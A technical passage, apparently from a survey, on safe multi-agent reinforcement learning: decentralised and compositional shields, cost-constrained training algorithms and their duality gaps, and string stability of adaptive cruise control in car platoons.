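The separate shields of 2022 still required every agent to have the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) removed that requirement. In one example, two agents must choose the same action in one situation and opposite actions in another, but only one agent can tell the situations apart. A shield is possible only if the other agent always takes the same action and the informed agent adapts. A shield for a whole board requires thousands of such choices, all compatible with one another. No algorithm can solve every problem of this type, so the paper's algorithm sometimes reports failure even when a shield exists.

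In the hardest test, two agents could see only adjacent squares and had to move at every step. Each had a flashlight that revealed the other agent up to five squares away but then needed time to recharge. On a 6 × 6 board with a recharge time of six steps, unshielded agents earned a reward of 83.5 and had 5.5 safety violations per 100 episodes. A central shield with full information reduced the reward to 76.9. Local shields reduced it to −23.8, or to 30.0 if they could also use the previous step's observation, although results varied widely between runs. With local shields, most of the drop in reward therefore came from missing information rather than from shielding itself.

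Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each local shield a longer memory. The designer writes a short program, with branches and loops, that lists which sets of states are acceptable next. Software turns the program into a global shield, which tracks the states the system could be in and assigns each agent a set of actions that is safe in combination with the others' sets. The software then derives a local shield for each agent, which keeps a list of all the global situations that fit the agent's own observations so far and permits only the actions that are acceptable in every one.

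A shield's memory makes a difference even for agents that see nothing. Blind agents' observations never change, so a shield without memory would have to permit the same actions at every step. Yang and Yoshida wrote a program of three successive positions that took two blind agents to their targets, and each local shield followed it step by step. A model checker, software that examines every possible run, confirmed that the agents could not collide.

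In less scripted tests, the pair compared two programs. The cautious one requires only that the next state be safe, and in practice it often makes the agents stand still. The permissive one has a separate branch for each combination of observations, so it rules out fewer actions. The table shows results on a 4 × 4 board with nine obstacles, where the agents picked at random from the permitted actions. "Sight" is the number of squares an agent can see in each direction.

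| Agents | Sight | Program | Collision | Shield failure | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | No shield | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 1 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | No shield | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

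A shield fails when it can find no action that is guaranteed to be safe. Even staying put may not qualify, because an unseen neighbour might move into the same square. With three agents that had a sight range of one square, this happened in 41.4% of runs. The study counts these runs separately from collisions, but a real robot would still have to do something. Extending the range to two squares almost eliminated the failures, so on a crowded floor better sensors might improve safety more than a more sophisticated shield.

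Yang and Yoshida also trained agents by Q-learning on a 3 × 3 board, where the shields did not fail. Penalizing collisions made their number fall faster but did not eliminate them, while the shielded agents never collided. The permissive shield gave the best results whether agents trained with it or received it afterwards. The drone in the last section, by contrast, flew worse when its filter was added after training. The difference may be that agents on a tiny board need few corrections and move in discrete steps, so corrections cannot make their motion jerky.

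### Errors in the model and agents outside the shield

All of these shields can fail if their models are wrong. In 2022, Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their model, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had an accurate one. The six squares show how easily a model can be wrong. Suppose blue is on square 1, orange is on square 2, and both choose left. A model that records only *d* and assumes that every move succeeds predicts that the agents will stay one square apart, so the shield allows both moves. But the wall stops blue, and orange runs into blue.

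*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that generates the model of a grid world from the definition of the board, so engineers no longer need to write it by hand. The software also attaches the finished shield to standard learning programs. If no action in a state is safe enough, the shield permits the least risky ones, which is an unsafe but possible way to handle a shield failure.

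Their software also covers agents that do not obey the shield. In one test, a learner had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling agent, which the shield treated as an opponent that could make any move the board's rules allowed. The shielded learner soon reached the goal and kept clear of the patrol. An unshielded learner never found a good way to avoid the patrol and kept getting caught throughout training. This worst-case approach worked because the board left room to escape, unlike the single doorway. The software still has to list every state of the model, so it works only for small boards, and Pranger and Könighofer leave support for a standard collection of multi-agent environments to future work.

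## Simulated robots trained under a limit on average harm

A four-legged robot with continuously moving joints has too many states to list, so engineers cannot build it a shield like those in the last section. They can still count how often something goes wrong. A simulator assigns a cost to each unsafe event, and the agents learn to earn as much reward as they can while keeping their average cost under a limit. This requires no model of the robot, but it allows some failures during and after training.

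### Putting a price on collisions

The usual formal setting is a constrained Markov game. It has states *s*, a joint action **a** made up of each agent's action *a<sup>i</sup>*, a reward *r* that all the agents share, and a cost function *C<sup>i</sup>* with a budget *c<sup>i</sup>* for each agent *i*. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, pose the problem as

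$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C^i(s_t,a^i_t)\Big]\le c^i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Many algorithms turn the budget into a price. They deduct λ points of reward for each unit of cost, and after each round of training they adjust λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

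Here *J<sub>C</sub>* is the measured average cost, *d* is the budget and η sets the size of the adjustment. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) interprets λ as the penalty for violating the constraint.

Suppose the delivery robots are allowed to bump into something once per hundred deliveries (*d* = 0.01), and the penalty for each bump starts at 20 points. Cutting a corner saves time worth 1.1 points but causes a bump on 5% of deliveries. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, so the robots cut the corner. With η = 100, the next penalty per bump is 20 + 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 24 points. The expected penalty is now 1.2 points, so the robots learn to take the corner slowly. If this reduces bumps to 0.5% of deliveries, the penalty per bump falls by half a point per round. After five rounds it is 21.5 points, and the expected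 penalty for cutting the corner is again below the 1.1 points gained.

Unlike in the grid worlds, the designers don't have to guess the right penalty, but the robots exceed the harm limit whenever the penalty falls too low. A penalty that stays high discourages exploration. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) notes that the penalty grows without bound while a constraint is violated, and that constrained agents often explore too little to find good joint behaviour.

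### The 2021 algorithms and their guarantee

Gu and colleagues introduced two algorithms that researchers still use as baselines. In multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), the agents update their policies one after another in random order. Each agent considers only policies close to its present one, because costs measured under the old policies are a poor guide to very different ones. If the joint policy changes from π to π̄, agent *i*'s cost obeys

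$$J^i(\bar\pi)\le J^i(\pi)+L^i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu\sum_h D(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu=\frac{4\gamma\max|A^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

*L<sup>i</sup>* is the predicted effect of the agent's own change. *D* measures how far each agent's policy has moved in the state where it moved most, and *A<sup>i</sup>* is the extra cost of an action compared with the policy's average. Each agent keeps its change small enough that every agent's bound stays within that agent's budget. If the first joint policy is within every budget, all later ones are too, and the reward never falls. This guarantee covers the whole learning phase, but only for expected cost.

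The practical algorithm takes much larger steps than the proof allows. In the benchmarks γ is 0.99, so ν is 39,600 times the largest value of |*A<sup>i</sup>*|. If that value is 1 and an agent has one unit of budget to spare, the policies may move by a total of only about 0.000025. Gu and colleagues let each agent in their main benchmark move by an average of 0.0065, and the bound for a move of that size allows the cost to rise by 257. Their practical version also averages *D* over sampled states instead of taking the maximum, and uses a linear approximation of the cost. When an update pushes the cost over budget, the algorithm takes a recovery step intended to bring it back down.

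The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses Lagrange multipliers and is simpler to run. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which Gu also led, states that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee that hard constraints are met.

The agents in the benchmarks were mostly groups of joints in a single simulated robot. In the Ant tasks, for example, several agents moved the legs of one four-legged robot along a corridor. Each step received a harm score of 1 if the robot was within 1.8 metres of a wall or had toppled over, and the limit was 0.2. Training started from unsafe policies, which the theorem does not cover, but harm scores soon fell within the limits. An unconstrained algorithm, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward on every task but broke the limits.

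### Violations during training

Gu and colleagues published cost curves but no count of violations. The closest substitute is in *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), which tested several algorithms at checkpoints during training on a later set of simulated locomotion tasks. In the paper's own method, also called Co2PO, agents post warnings to one another when they predict danger. MAPPO is a standard algorithm that ignores costs.

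| Method | Highest cost at a checkpoint | Final cost | Best return within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 855 | 525.34 | 866 |
| MACPO | 79 | 6.94 | 738 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1.54 | 1,593 |
| Co2PO | 231 | 12.30 | 1,709 |

MACPO has a stronger theoretical guarantee than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but the harm it caused peaked far higher. Co2PO deliberately allows early violations of the limit, and it earned about 7% more total reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian. The figures are averages from separate test episodes without random exploration, so harm during training may have been higher.

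*TRIDENT* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does report violations during training. Its method had 76.3% fewer violations than MACPO in simulations that included drones and road junctions. The method replaces the multiplier with a requirement that any excess over the harm limit shrink at each step. The paper's bound on total violation still grows with the square root of the number of training rounds, so quadrupling the rounds doubles the bound.

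### Who pays for a shared collision

In Gu and colleagues' formulation, an agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action. That works for a robot that drives too close to a wall, but a collision between two robots depends on both robots' actions.

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots pushing one large load towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If all three receive the same penalty, the two that should keep pushing forwards also learn to stop, and the load gets stuck.

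The method divides the penalty among the robots according to how strongly each one's action affected the worst violation of the episode. It calculates this influence using a simulator whose equations can be differentiated. If the load goes 0.1 metres deeper into the obstacle and the three robots' influences are in the ratio 6:3:1, their penalties are 0.18, 0.09 and 0.03 instead of 0.1 each, so the average penalty stays the same.

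The table shows how the trained policies performed with one obstacle in the way.

| Method | Reached the goal | Never hit the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

Dividing the blame helped a great deal here, but the load still hit the obstacle in 18% of episodes. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL avoided collisions in 17.4% of episodes, compared with 21.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and only 3.5% of SafeDiSTL's episodes were both safe and successful.

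The division of blame is also crude. The method measures how much a robot influenced the violation but not in which direction, so a robot that was pushing the load away from the obstacle can receive the most blame. And it assigns blame only for the deepest violation so far in an episode, so shallower collisions later in that episode add none.

### When no price gives a permitted policy

With a single learner, the multiplier method can in principle find the best policy that the limit on average harm permits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves this for a general class of policies. The duality gap is the difference between the optimal value of the dual problem, which the multiplier method solves, and the best value that a policy can achieve within the limit. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and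 Zhou, 2024) proves that the gap can be positive when several agents choose their actions independently.

Their example has two agents with two actions each, and it can be retold with the delivery robots. Two robots carry supplies together to ward A or ward B. They choose at the same moment without communicating, and a trip succeeds only if they choose the same ward. Each ward must receive supplies on at least one trip in sixteen. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the first and second robot choose A. The task is then

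$$\max_{p,q}\ pq+(1-p)(1-q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad pq\ge\tfrac1{16},\quad (1-p)(1-q)\ge\tfrac1{16}.$$

One of the two best solutions is *p* = *q* = 1/4. Both robots then go to A on 1/16 of trips and to B on 9/16, so 62.5% of trips succeed.

The multiplier method never finds this solution. It adds a bonus to deliveries at whichever ward receives too few. For any pair of bonuses, the robots do best by always going to the ward with the larger one, which leaves the other ward with no deliveries. The neglected ward's bonus then rises until both robots switch. When Chen and colleagues ran the method, it alternated between these two policies, each of which broke a constraint. If the robots could see the same coin toss before each trip, every trip would succeed and each ward would get half. The pricing problem suggests this value, but robots that randomize separately cannot reach it. In the paper's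 units, the value is 2 with the shared coin toss and 1.25 with separate randomization, a gap of 0.75.

Longer training does not remove the problem, because the general bound by Chen and colleagues allows a lasting violation proportional to the gap. Neural networks do not remove it either, since *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) finds that the gap persists when a limited set of parameters describes the policies. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that the gap is zero for cooperating teams, but the proof requires a convex set of policies, meaning roughly that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. The set of policies available to the robots without a shared coin is not convex, which probably explains the different result.

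Chen and colleagues also tried an algorithm without multipliers. It first reduces any constraint violation and tries to increase reward only when every constraint is nearly met. It solved the example above, but in a second example it never reached a permitted policy, while the multiplier method found the best one in a single round. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that guarantees safe exploration by changing one agent's policy at a time, but only in problems small enough to list in a table. The agents end in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own policy, but this may be worse than the best joint policy.

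### Limits that hold at every state

An average can hide a serious failure, so some researchers have returned to requiring safety at every state. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, use a function *h* that is negative exactly in failure states. For a joint policy π they define the safety value

$$V(x)=\min_{t\ge0}\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}h(x_t),\qquad x_0=x,\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\pi(x_t)).$$

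The discount γ<sub>h</sub> makes the calculation converge without changing the sign of *h*. *V*(*x*) is therefore non-negative exactly when the agents can start at *x*, follow π and never fail. These states form a safe set for π.

The agents take turns improving this value, each choosing its safest action while the others' actions stay fixed. With ten agents and five actions each, they compare 50 options per state instead of almost 10 million. Each agent also learns a second policy for the task. When the system is inside the safe set, this policy maximizes reward using only actions that keep the system there, and when the system is outside, the policy reduces violations.

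Li and Azizan prove that the process converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy within the constraints. The safe set it finds may be too small. Suppose two robots are carrying a bed towards a pillar and must both steer left to avoid it. If only one steers, the bed twists and hits the pillar. If one robot goes straight, the other's safest response may therefore be to go straight too, so the algorithm can classify a safe state as unsafe.

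The proof assumes a finite system with no randomness, and the exact algorithm needs to know *f*. The practical version, MADAC, approximates the calculation with neural networks. It earned more reward than earlier methods and reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

The safety layer that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe, works like the nearest-action filters for a single robot. If no action satisfies the constraint, it has no replacement to offer. A soft-constraint layer avoids this by allowing a shortfall ε at a high price ρ:

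$$\min_{u',\,\varepsilon\ge0}\ \|u'-u\|^2+\rho\,\varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,u')\le d+\varepsilon.$$

Here *u* is the proposed action, *u*′ its replacement and *c* the predicted cost. The two robots that approached head-on at 1.5 metres per second each, one metre apart, could not stop in time. If *c* measures the shortfall in stopping distance, a soft layer with a large ρ applies full braking, and the robots meet at 0.5 metres per second each instead of 1.5. The layer limits the damage, but a perfect filter would have prevented the situation, and the layer is safe only while ε stays at zero.

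### When a budget is enough

Budgets are attractive because they need little preparation. The agents learn from recorded costs, so the same algorithm can train legged robots, drones and robot arms without a finite model of any of them. Meng and colleagues also scaled their method to 32 agents, far more than the central shields in the grid worlds could handle. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) trained policies on small groups and applied them to larger ones without retraining. Some newer methods need more preparation; SafeDiSTL, for example, needs a simulator to assign blame.

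The main objection is that learners tend to cause as much harm as the limit allows. Du and colleagues trained two agents to navigate around two obstacles in episodes of 100 steps, with a limit of either 1 or 6 collisions per agent. In both cases the average number of collisions settled near the limit. This is expected mathematically whenever a riskier route earns more reward, because agents below the limit could earn more by taking more risk.

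A limit of one collision per hundred episodes permits 200 collisions over 20,000 episodes. In the Cross task, the unshielded agents had about that many and the shielded agents had none. A lower limit permits fewer collisions but is harder to check. At a rate of one collision per 10,000 episodes, a test of 10,000 episodes would contain no collision about 37% of the time, so a test without collisions would be weak evidence that the policy meets the limit.

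Budgets therefore suit harms that matter mainly in total, such as battery wear, delays or light contact between slow trolleys. They are a poor fit for harms that are unacceptable even once. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of exceeding a robot's torque limit, which can cause irreversible damage the first time it happens.

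## A line of cars: avoiding crashes and damping waves

Even one crash at speed is unacceptable, so limiting average harm is not enough for cars that learn to follow one another. Shields could rule out crashes, but a central shield for ten cars would be far too large to compute. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), gives each car a small shield and proves that these shields together keep the whole line safe. A line that never crashes can still amplify slowdowns. In road tests, cars under automatic cruise control have turned a light slowdown at the front of a line into a heavy one at the back.

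### Why no car can protect itself alone

Brorholt and colleagues simulate ten cars in a single lane, numbered from the back, so car 10 leads. Car 10 speeds up and slows down at random, and a separate agent controls each of the other nine. Once a second, each agent chooses to brake, coast or accelerate, which changes its car's speed by −2, 0 or 2 metres per second. Cars can travel at up to 20 metres per second forwards and 10 in reverse. Each agent observes its own car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars touch, both are damaged and stop.

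A natural plan is to make each agent responsible for the gap in front of it, and this works for car 1. Suppose cars 1 and 2 are both travelling at 20 metres per second. If car 1 coasts for a second while car 2 brakes, car 1 ends up 2 metres per second faster. In the worst case, car 2 keeps braking until it stops and then reverses. Even if car 1 brakes as hard as it can, the gap shrinks by 30 metres before the speeds match again. A shield must therefore allow car 1 to coast only if the gap is more than 30 metres. Otherwise car 1 must brake, which is always enough here because both cars have the same brakes.

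The plan fails for car 2 because car 1 could hit it from behind. Car 2 would then be stuck, unable to back away if car 3 reversed or to keep up if car 3 drove off. Car 2's shield has to allow for everything that can happen in the model, including this collision, so no action is certain to keep the front gap within its limits. The safe set is therefore empty, and no shield exists. Letting car 2 observe the gap behind it would not help, because if car 1 keeps accelerating, car 2 cannot get away without hitting car 3.

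### Promises ordered from the back

Human drivers deal with this by relying on the driver behind to keep a distance. The formal version is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove a whole system safe by letting each part rely on stated promises of other parts. Write ⟨*A*⟩ *C* ⟨*G*⟩ for "component *C* guarantees *G* as long as *A* holds", and let φ<sub>i</sub> be car *i*'s promise to keep its front gap between 0 and 200 metres. The proof for the line of cars is then a chain:

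$$\langle\text{true}\rangle\,\text{car}_1\,\langle\varphi_1\rangle,\qquad \langle\varphi_1\rangle\,\text{car}_2\,\langle\varphi_2\rangle,\qquad \langle\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2\rangle\,\text{car}_3\,\langle\varphi_3\rangle,\quad\dots$$

To compute car 2's shield, the software first deletes from the model every move by car 1 that would break its promise. In the remaining model, nothing can hit car 2 from behind, so the backwards calculation used for the grid worlds finds a shield. The cars don't have to communicate on the road, because the designers assigned responsibility for each gap when they computed the shields.

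The order of the promises matters because circular reasoning can "prove" that an unsafe system is safe. Suppose two robots in a corridor each promise to keep right as long as the other does. If both swerve left at the same moment, they collide, yet neither has broken its promise, because the other didn't keep right. The line of cars avoids this circularity because car 1's promise holds whatever the other cars do. Car 2's promise therefore holds too, and so on up to car 9. No car needs a promise from the car in front, because its shield already allows for anything that car can do in the model.

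On a real road, two of these assumptions could fail. If car 10 hit a stationary lorry, it would stop much faster than the model allows, and car 9 might be too close to avoid hitting car 10. And if a person drove car 4, car 5 would no longer have a guarantee against being hit from behind.

Designers choose the promises, a task Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". The contract-based shields of Adalat and colleagues automate part of this work and also make some circular promises safe. Their software tests a complete set of promises at once by searching for a group of situations in which no promise is broken, every agent has at least one permitted action, and every combination of permitted actions leads back into the group. Agents that start in this group can never leave it, so all the promises hold at every step. The two corridor robots would pass this test if each promised to keep right unconditionally.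 In a small version of the platoon, with three cars that never exceed 2 metres per second, the software certified 22 of 12,001 candidate sets of promises.

### Seconds instead of hours

The chain of promises also makes the calculation much smaller. With speeds in steps of 2 metres per second and gaps in whole metres, two neighbouring cars have about 51,000 possible states, three have about 160 million, and ten have more than 10<sup>32</sup>.

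Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars but stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the computation done. They then simplified the problem by lowering the largest permitted gap from 200 metres to 50. Computing the central shield then took 78 minutes, while computing the separate shields took 3 seconds. With gaps of up to 200 metres, a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds to compute. Copies of that shield were enough for the ten-car line because all nine agents face the same problem once they can rely on the car behind.

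Giving each car its own shield can make cars brake when a central shield would not. Suppose car 8 is 20 metres behind car 9 and both are driving at 20 metres per second. A central shield could let them coast together, because it controls both. Car 8's own shield must allow for car 9 braking, so it makes car 8 brake.

### Training from the front

Shields also simplify the learning, because they prevent the crashes through which a car could be affected by the cars behind it. What a car observes then depends only on the cars ahead, so the agents can learn one at a time, starting at the front. Car 9 learns to follow car 10 and then stops learning, car 8 learns to follow car 9, and so on down the line. Brorholt and colleagues call this cascading learning. The training order is the reverse of the order of the promises, which run from the back of the line to the front.

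Each agent learns behind cars whose policies no longer change, which avoids the non-stationarity that the two robots at the doorway faced. It also means that each agent meets the same traffic after training as during it. If engineers later retrain car 9, the cars behind it remain safe, but they learned to follow a car that drove differently. To restore their performance, the engineers would have to retrain those cars too, in order.

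An agent's driving cost is the sum of its front gaps over 100 seconds, so shorter gaps are better. The table gives the total for all nine agents. The average gap is that total divided by nine cars and 100 seconds.

| Method | Driving cost | Average gap | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted actions | 71,871 | 80 m | Yes |
| One policy that controls all nine cars | Slightly below random | Almost 80 m | Yes |
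| Training in sequence, best result | 26,435 | 29 m | Yes |
| MAPPO, best run | 16,854 | At most 19 m | No |

In theory, the single policy for all the cars could have done better than separate ones, but it has to choose among 19,683 joint actions each second, and more training did not improve it. Training in sequence quickly reached a much lower cost, and repeated runs gave similar results.

MAPPO, the standard algorithm from the last section, trained without a shield and with a penalty of 1,600 for every second in an unsafe state. The team chose this value by doubling the penalty until safety began to get worse. The best MAPPO policy kept the cars very close together, at the risk of a crash. Other runs did far worse, and their costs were often above 100,000, mostly from penalties for unsafe states. The shielded cars had no violations in the tests, but their average gap was at least 10 metres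 larger. Some of that extra distance is due to the cautious model, in which the car in front may brake to a stop and then reverse. If cars could not reverse, coasting at 20 metres per second would be safe at gaps of more than 20 metres instead of 30.

When agents train in sequence, each is trained to reduce only its own cost. If every agent finds its best policy, and that policy is unique each time, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can do better without another doing worse. The total cost may still be higher than necessary. For example, car 9 might keep its gap short by immediately copying every change in car 10's speed. This would make car 9 harder to follow, so car 8 might need a longer gap, which car 9's cost does not include.

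Brorholt and colleagues also tested the method on a system that is not a line, a simulated chemical plant with ten production units that feed one another. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the customers must never run dry. One of these two cannot guarantee alone that it will not run dry, because its outside supplier is too small to meet the highest demand. The designers therefore required every unit to guarantee that it would not run dry, with the units furthest upstream doing so without relying on other units. Computing the shields took less than a second. Training in sequence reduced the cost of bought-in material to 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy and 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO agents.

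### Seven production cars that amplify a slowdown

Suppose car 9 slightly exaggerates car 10's changes in speed, car 8 does the same with car 9's, and so on down the line. Small changes in speed at the front then become large ones at the back, even if no cars collide. A line of cars is string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car, and string unstable if some disturbances grow.

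Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the distance and relative speed of the car in front and adjusts speed to keep the gap the driver has chosen. The software is secret, so the team treated each car as a black box. The tests therefore apply equally to hand-written and learned controllers.

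A lead car drove set speed patterns for more than 1,200 miles while a test car followed with its ACC on, and satellite receivers recorded both. The team fitted a simple equation of motion to each test car. The fitted equations predicted that a line of cars of any of the seven models would amplify disturbances, at both the shortest and the longest gap setting.

They then checked one model with a real line of eight cars. Seven identical cars, on the shortest gap setting, followed a lead car that slowed from 50 mph to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front. The last car fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC worked, and the system handed control back to the driver. The 6 mph slowdown had grown to 25 mph over seven cars, an average increase of about 23% per car. The fitted equation had predicted a slowdown of only 21 mph, so the calculations may understate how unstable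 these cars are.

### When a wave shrinks

The condition for string stability follows from the equation of motion, if the sensors' delay is left out. Let *u* be the speed of the car in front, *v* the follower's speed and *s* the gap. The follower aims for a gap of η + *tv*, where η is the gap at standstill and *t* is the time gap in seconds. Two gains set how strongly it reacts, *k*<sub>1</sub> to an error in the gap and *k*<sub>2</sub> to a difference in speed:

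$$\dot s=u-v,\qquad \dot v=k_1(s-\eta-tv)+k_2(u-v).$$

Differentiating the second equation and inserting the first gives

$$\ddot v+(k_1t+k_2)\,\dot v+k_1v=k_2\dot u+k_1u.$$

Now suppose the speed of the car in front swings up and down around a steady value in a regular wave that takes 2π/ω seconds. The follower's speed then swings in the same rhythm. Let *G* be the size of the follower's swing divided by the size of the swing in front. From the last equation,

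$$G^2=\frac{k_1^2+k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1-\omega^2)^2+\omega^2(k_1t+k_2)^2}.$$

The wave does not grow if *G* is at most 1, which means that the numerator is no larger than the denominator. Multiplying out, cancelling the terms that appear on both sides and dividing by ω² leaves

$$\omega^2+k_1^2t^2+2k_1k_2t-2k_1\ge 0.$$

Slow waves are the hardest to damp, because their ω² is close to zero. The inequality therefore holds for all waves only if the other three terms add up to at least zero. Dividing them by *k*<sub>1</sub> gives the condition

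$$k_1t^2+2k_2t\ge 2.$$

For a car with a time gap of 1.5 seconds and both gains equal to 0.2, the left side is 0.2 × 2.25 + 2 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.05, so the car is string unstable. Waves with a period of less than about 14 seconds shrink, and slower ones grow. The worst wave has a period of about 21 seconds and grows by 12% per car, so it more than doubles over seven cars and becomes ten times as large over twenty. With these gains, the car would need a time gap of 2.3 seconds to be string stable. At 30 metres per second that adds about 24 metres to each gap, so fewer cars fit on the road. The car could instead keep the 1.5-second gap and react more strongly to differences in speed, with *k*<sub>2</sub> at 0.52 or more.

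The next table applies the condition to the values that Gunter and colleagues fitted to the seven cars. String stability requires a result of at least 2.

| Car | Shortest time gap | Result | Longest time gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full-size sedan) | 0.82 s | 0.59 | 2.05 s | 0.74 |
| B (compact sedan) | 0.73 s | 0.30 | 2.02 s | 0.56 |
| C (compact hybrid) | 0.91 s | 0.51 | 1.99 s | 0.67 |
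| D (compact SUV) | 0.54 s | 0.32 | 1.85 s | 0.89 |
| E (compact SUV) | 1.13 s | 0.44 | 1.79 s | 0.68 |
| F (mid-size SUV) | 0.70 s | 0.30 | 1.73 s | 0.69 |
| G (full-size SUV) | 0.55 s | 0.30 | 1.76 s | 0.60 |

None of the cars comes close to 2. The fitted delays of 0.15 to 0.99 seconds leave them even further short, because a delay raises the value that the left side has to reach.

A test with five or ten cars could miss an instability that shows only in a longer line. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) fitted the same kind of equation to a 2015 luxury electric sedan. On the shortest gap setting, the wave that grew most had a period of about 31 seconds and grew by 15% per car. On the longest setting, it had a period of about 100 seconds and grew by less than 5% per car. When the team simulated sudden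 braking in front of a line of 15 of these cars on the longest setting, the disturbance shrank, but in lines of more than about 30 cars it began to grow again. Braking produces both quick and slow waves, and the quick ones die out first, so the slow waves' growth becomes visible only in a long line.

### Tests of newer cars

Later tests have mostly confirmed these results. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) analyses two track tests from 2019, one in Sweden with five commercial ACC cars and one in Hungary with ten, and finds string instability in both. The longest gap setting consistently amplified disturbances less than shorter settings did, even in cars of the same model. In 2019, a research team from the Czech Technical University also demonstrated string instability at a Czech airfield, using cars brought by volunteers (AA4CC, 2019).

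Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, review these and other experiments and conclude that commercial ACC is still not string stable. They attribute this to slow responses, which manufacturers accept to keep the ride smooth and comfortable. In the Swedish test, the cars took between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds to respond. Keeping a line together is even harder on public roads. When Knoop, Wang and colleagues drove seven cars with ACC and automatic lane centring in a line for almost 500 kilometres, other drivers kept cutting in. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that there was a risk of collision.

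One newer car started a wave without any disturbance. In November 2023, a team from the European Commission's research centre drove three cars with advanced driver assistance for about 3,000 kilometres in Germany. *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the three could not hold a constant speed behind a leader that was driving steadily. Its speed swung by about 0.9 metres per second in each direction every 27 seconds, and the car behind it did not damp the swing. A car with the gains in the worked example would amplify a wave with this period by about 10%. A driver might hardly notice the oscillation, which raised the car's own fuel use by only about 1% in the team's simulations. But adding it to the leader's speed in a line of 20 simulated ACC cars more than doubled the line's typical acceleration.

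Electric cars may do better. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared 269 pairs of cars in which an electric car followed under ACC with 57 pairs in which a combustion car did. The electric cars followed more closely and more smoothly, and had over 85% fewer critical safety events. Their motors respond faster and can also brake, which should help. But these results are for pairs of cars, and a follower that drives smoothly behind one leader may still slightly amplify slow waves, as the 2015 electric sedan did.

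It is less clear whether ACC is worse than human driving. In *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency*, 87.5% of the estimates for manual driving were on the stable side of the threshold. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) also finds that simulated human drivers damp disturbances better than a line of ACC cars, and suggests that this is partly because people adapt their spacing to their speed more flexibly. However, the simulation represents only one ACC system, and human driving is not reliably stable either. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a well-known 2008 experiment in which 22 drivers started evenly spaced on a circular track and soon produced a traffic jam without any outside cause.

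### Safe gaps and growing waves

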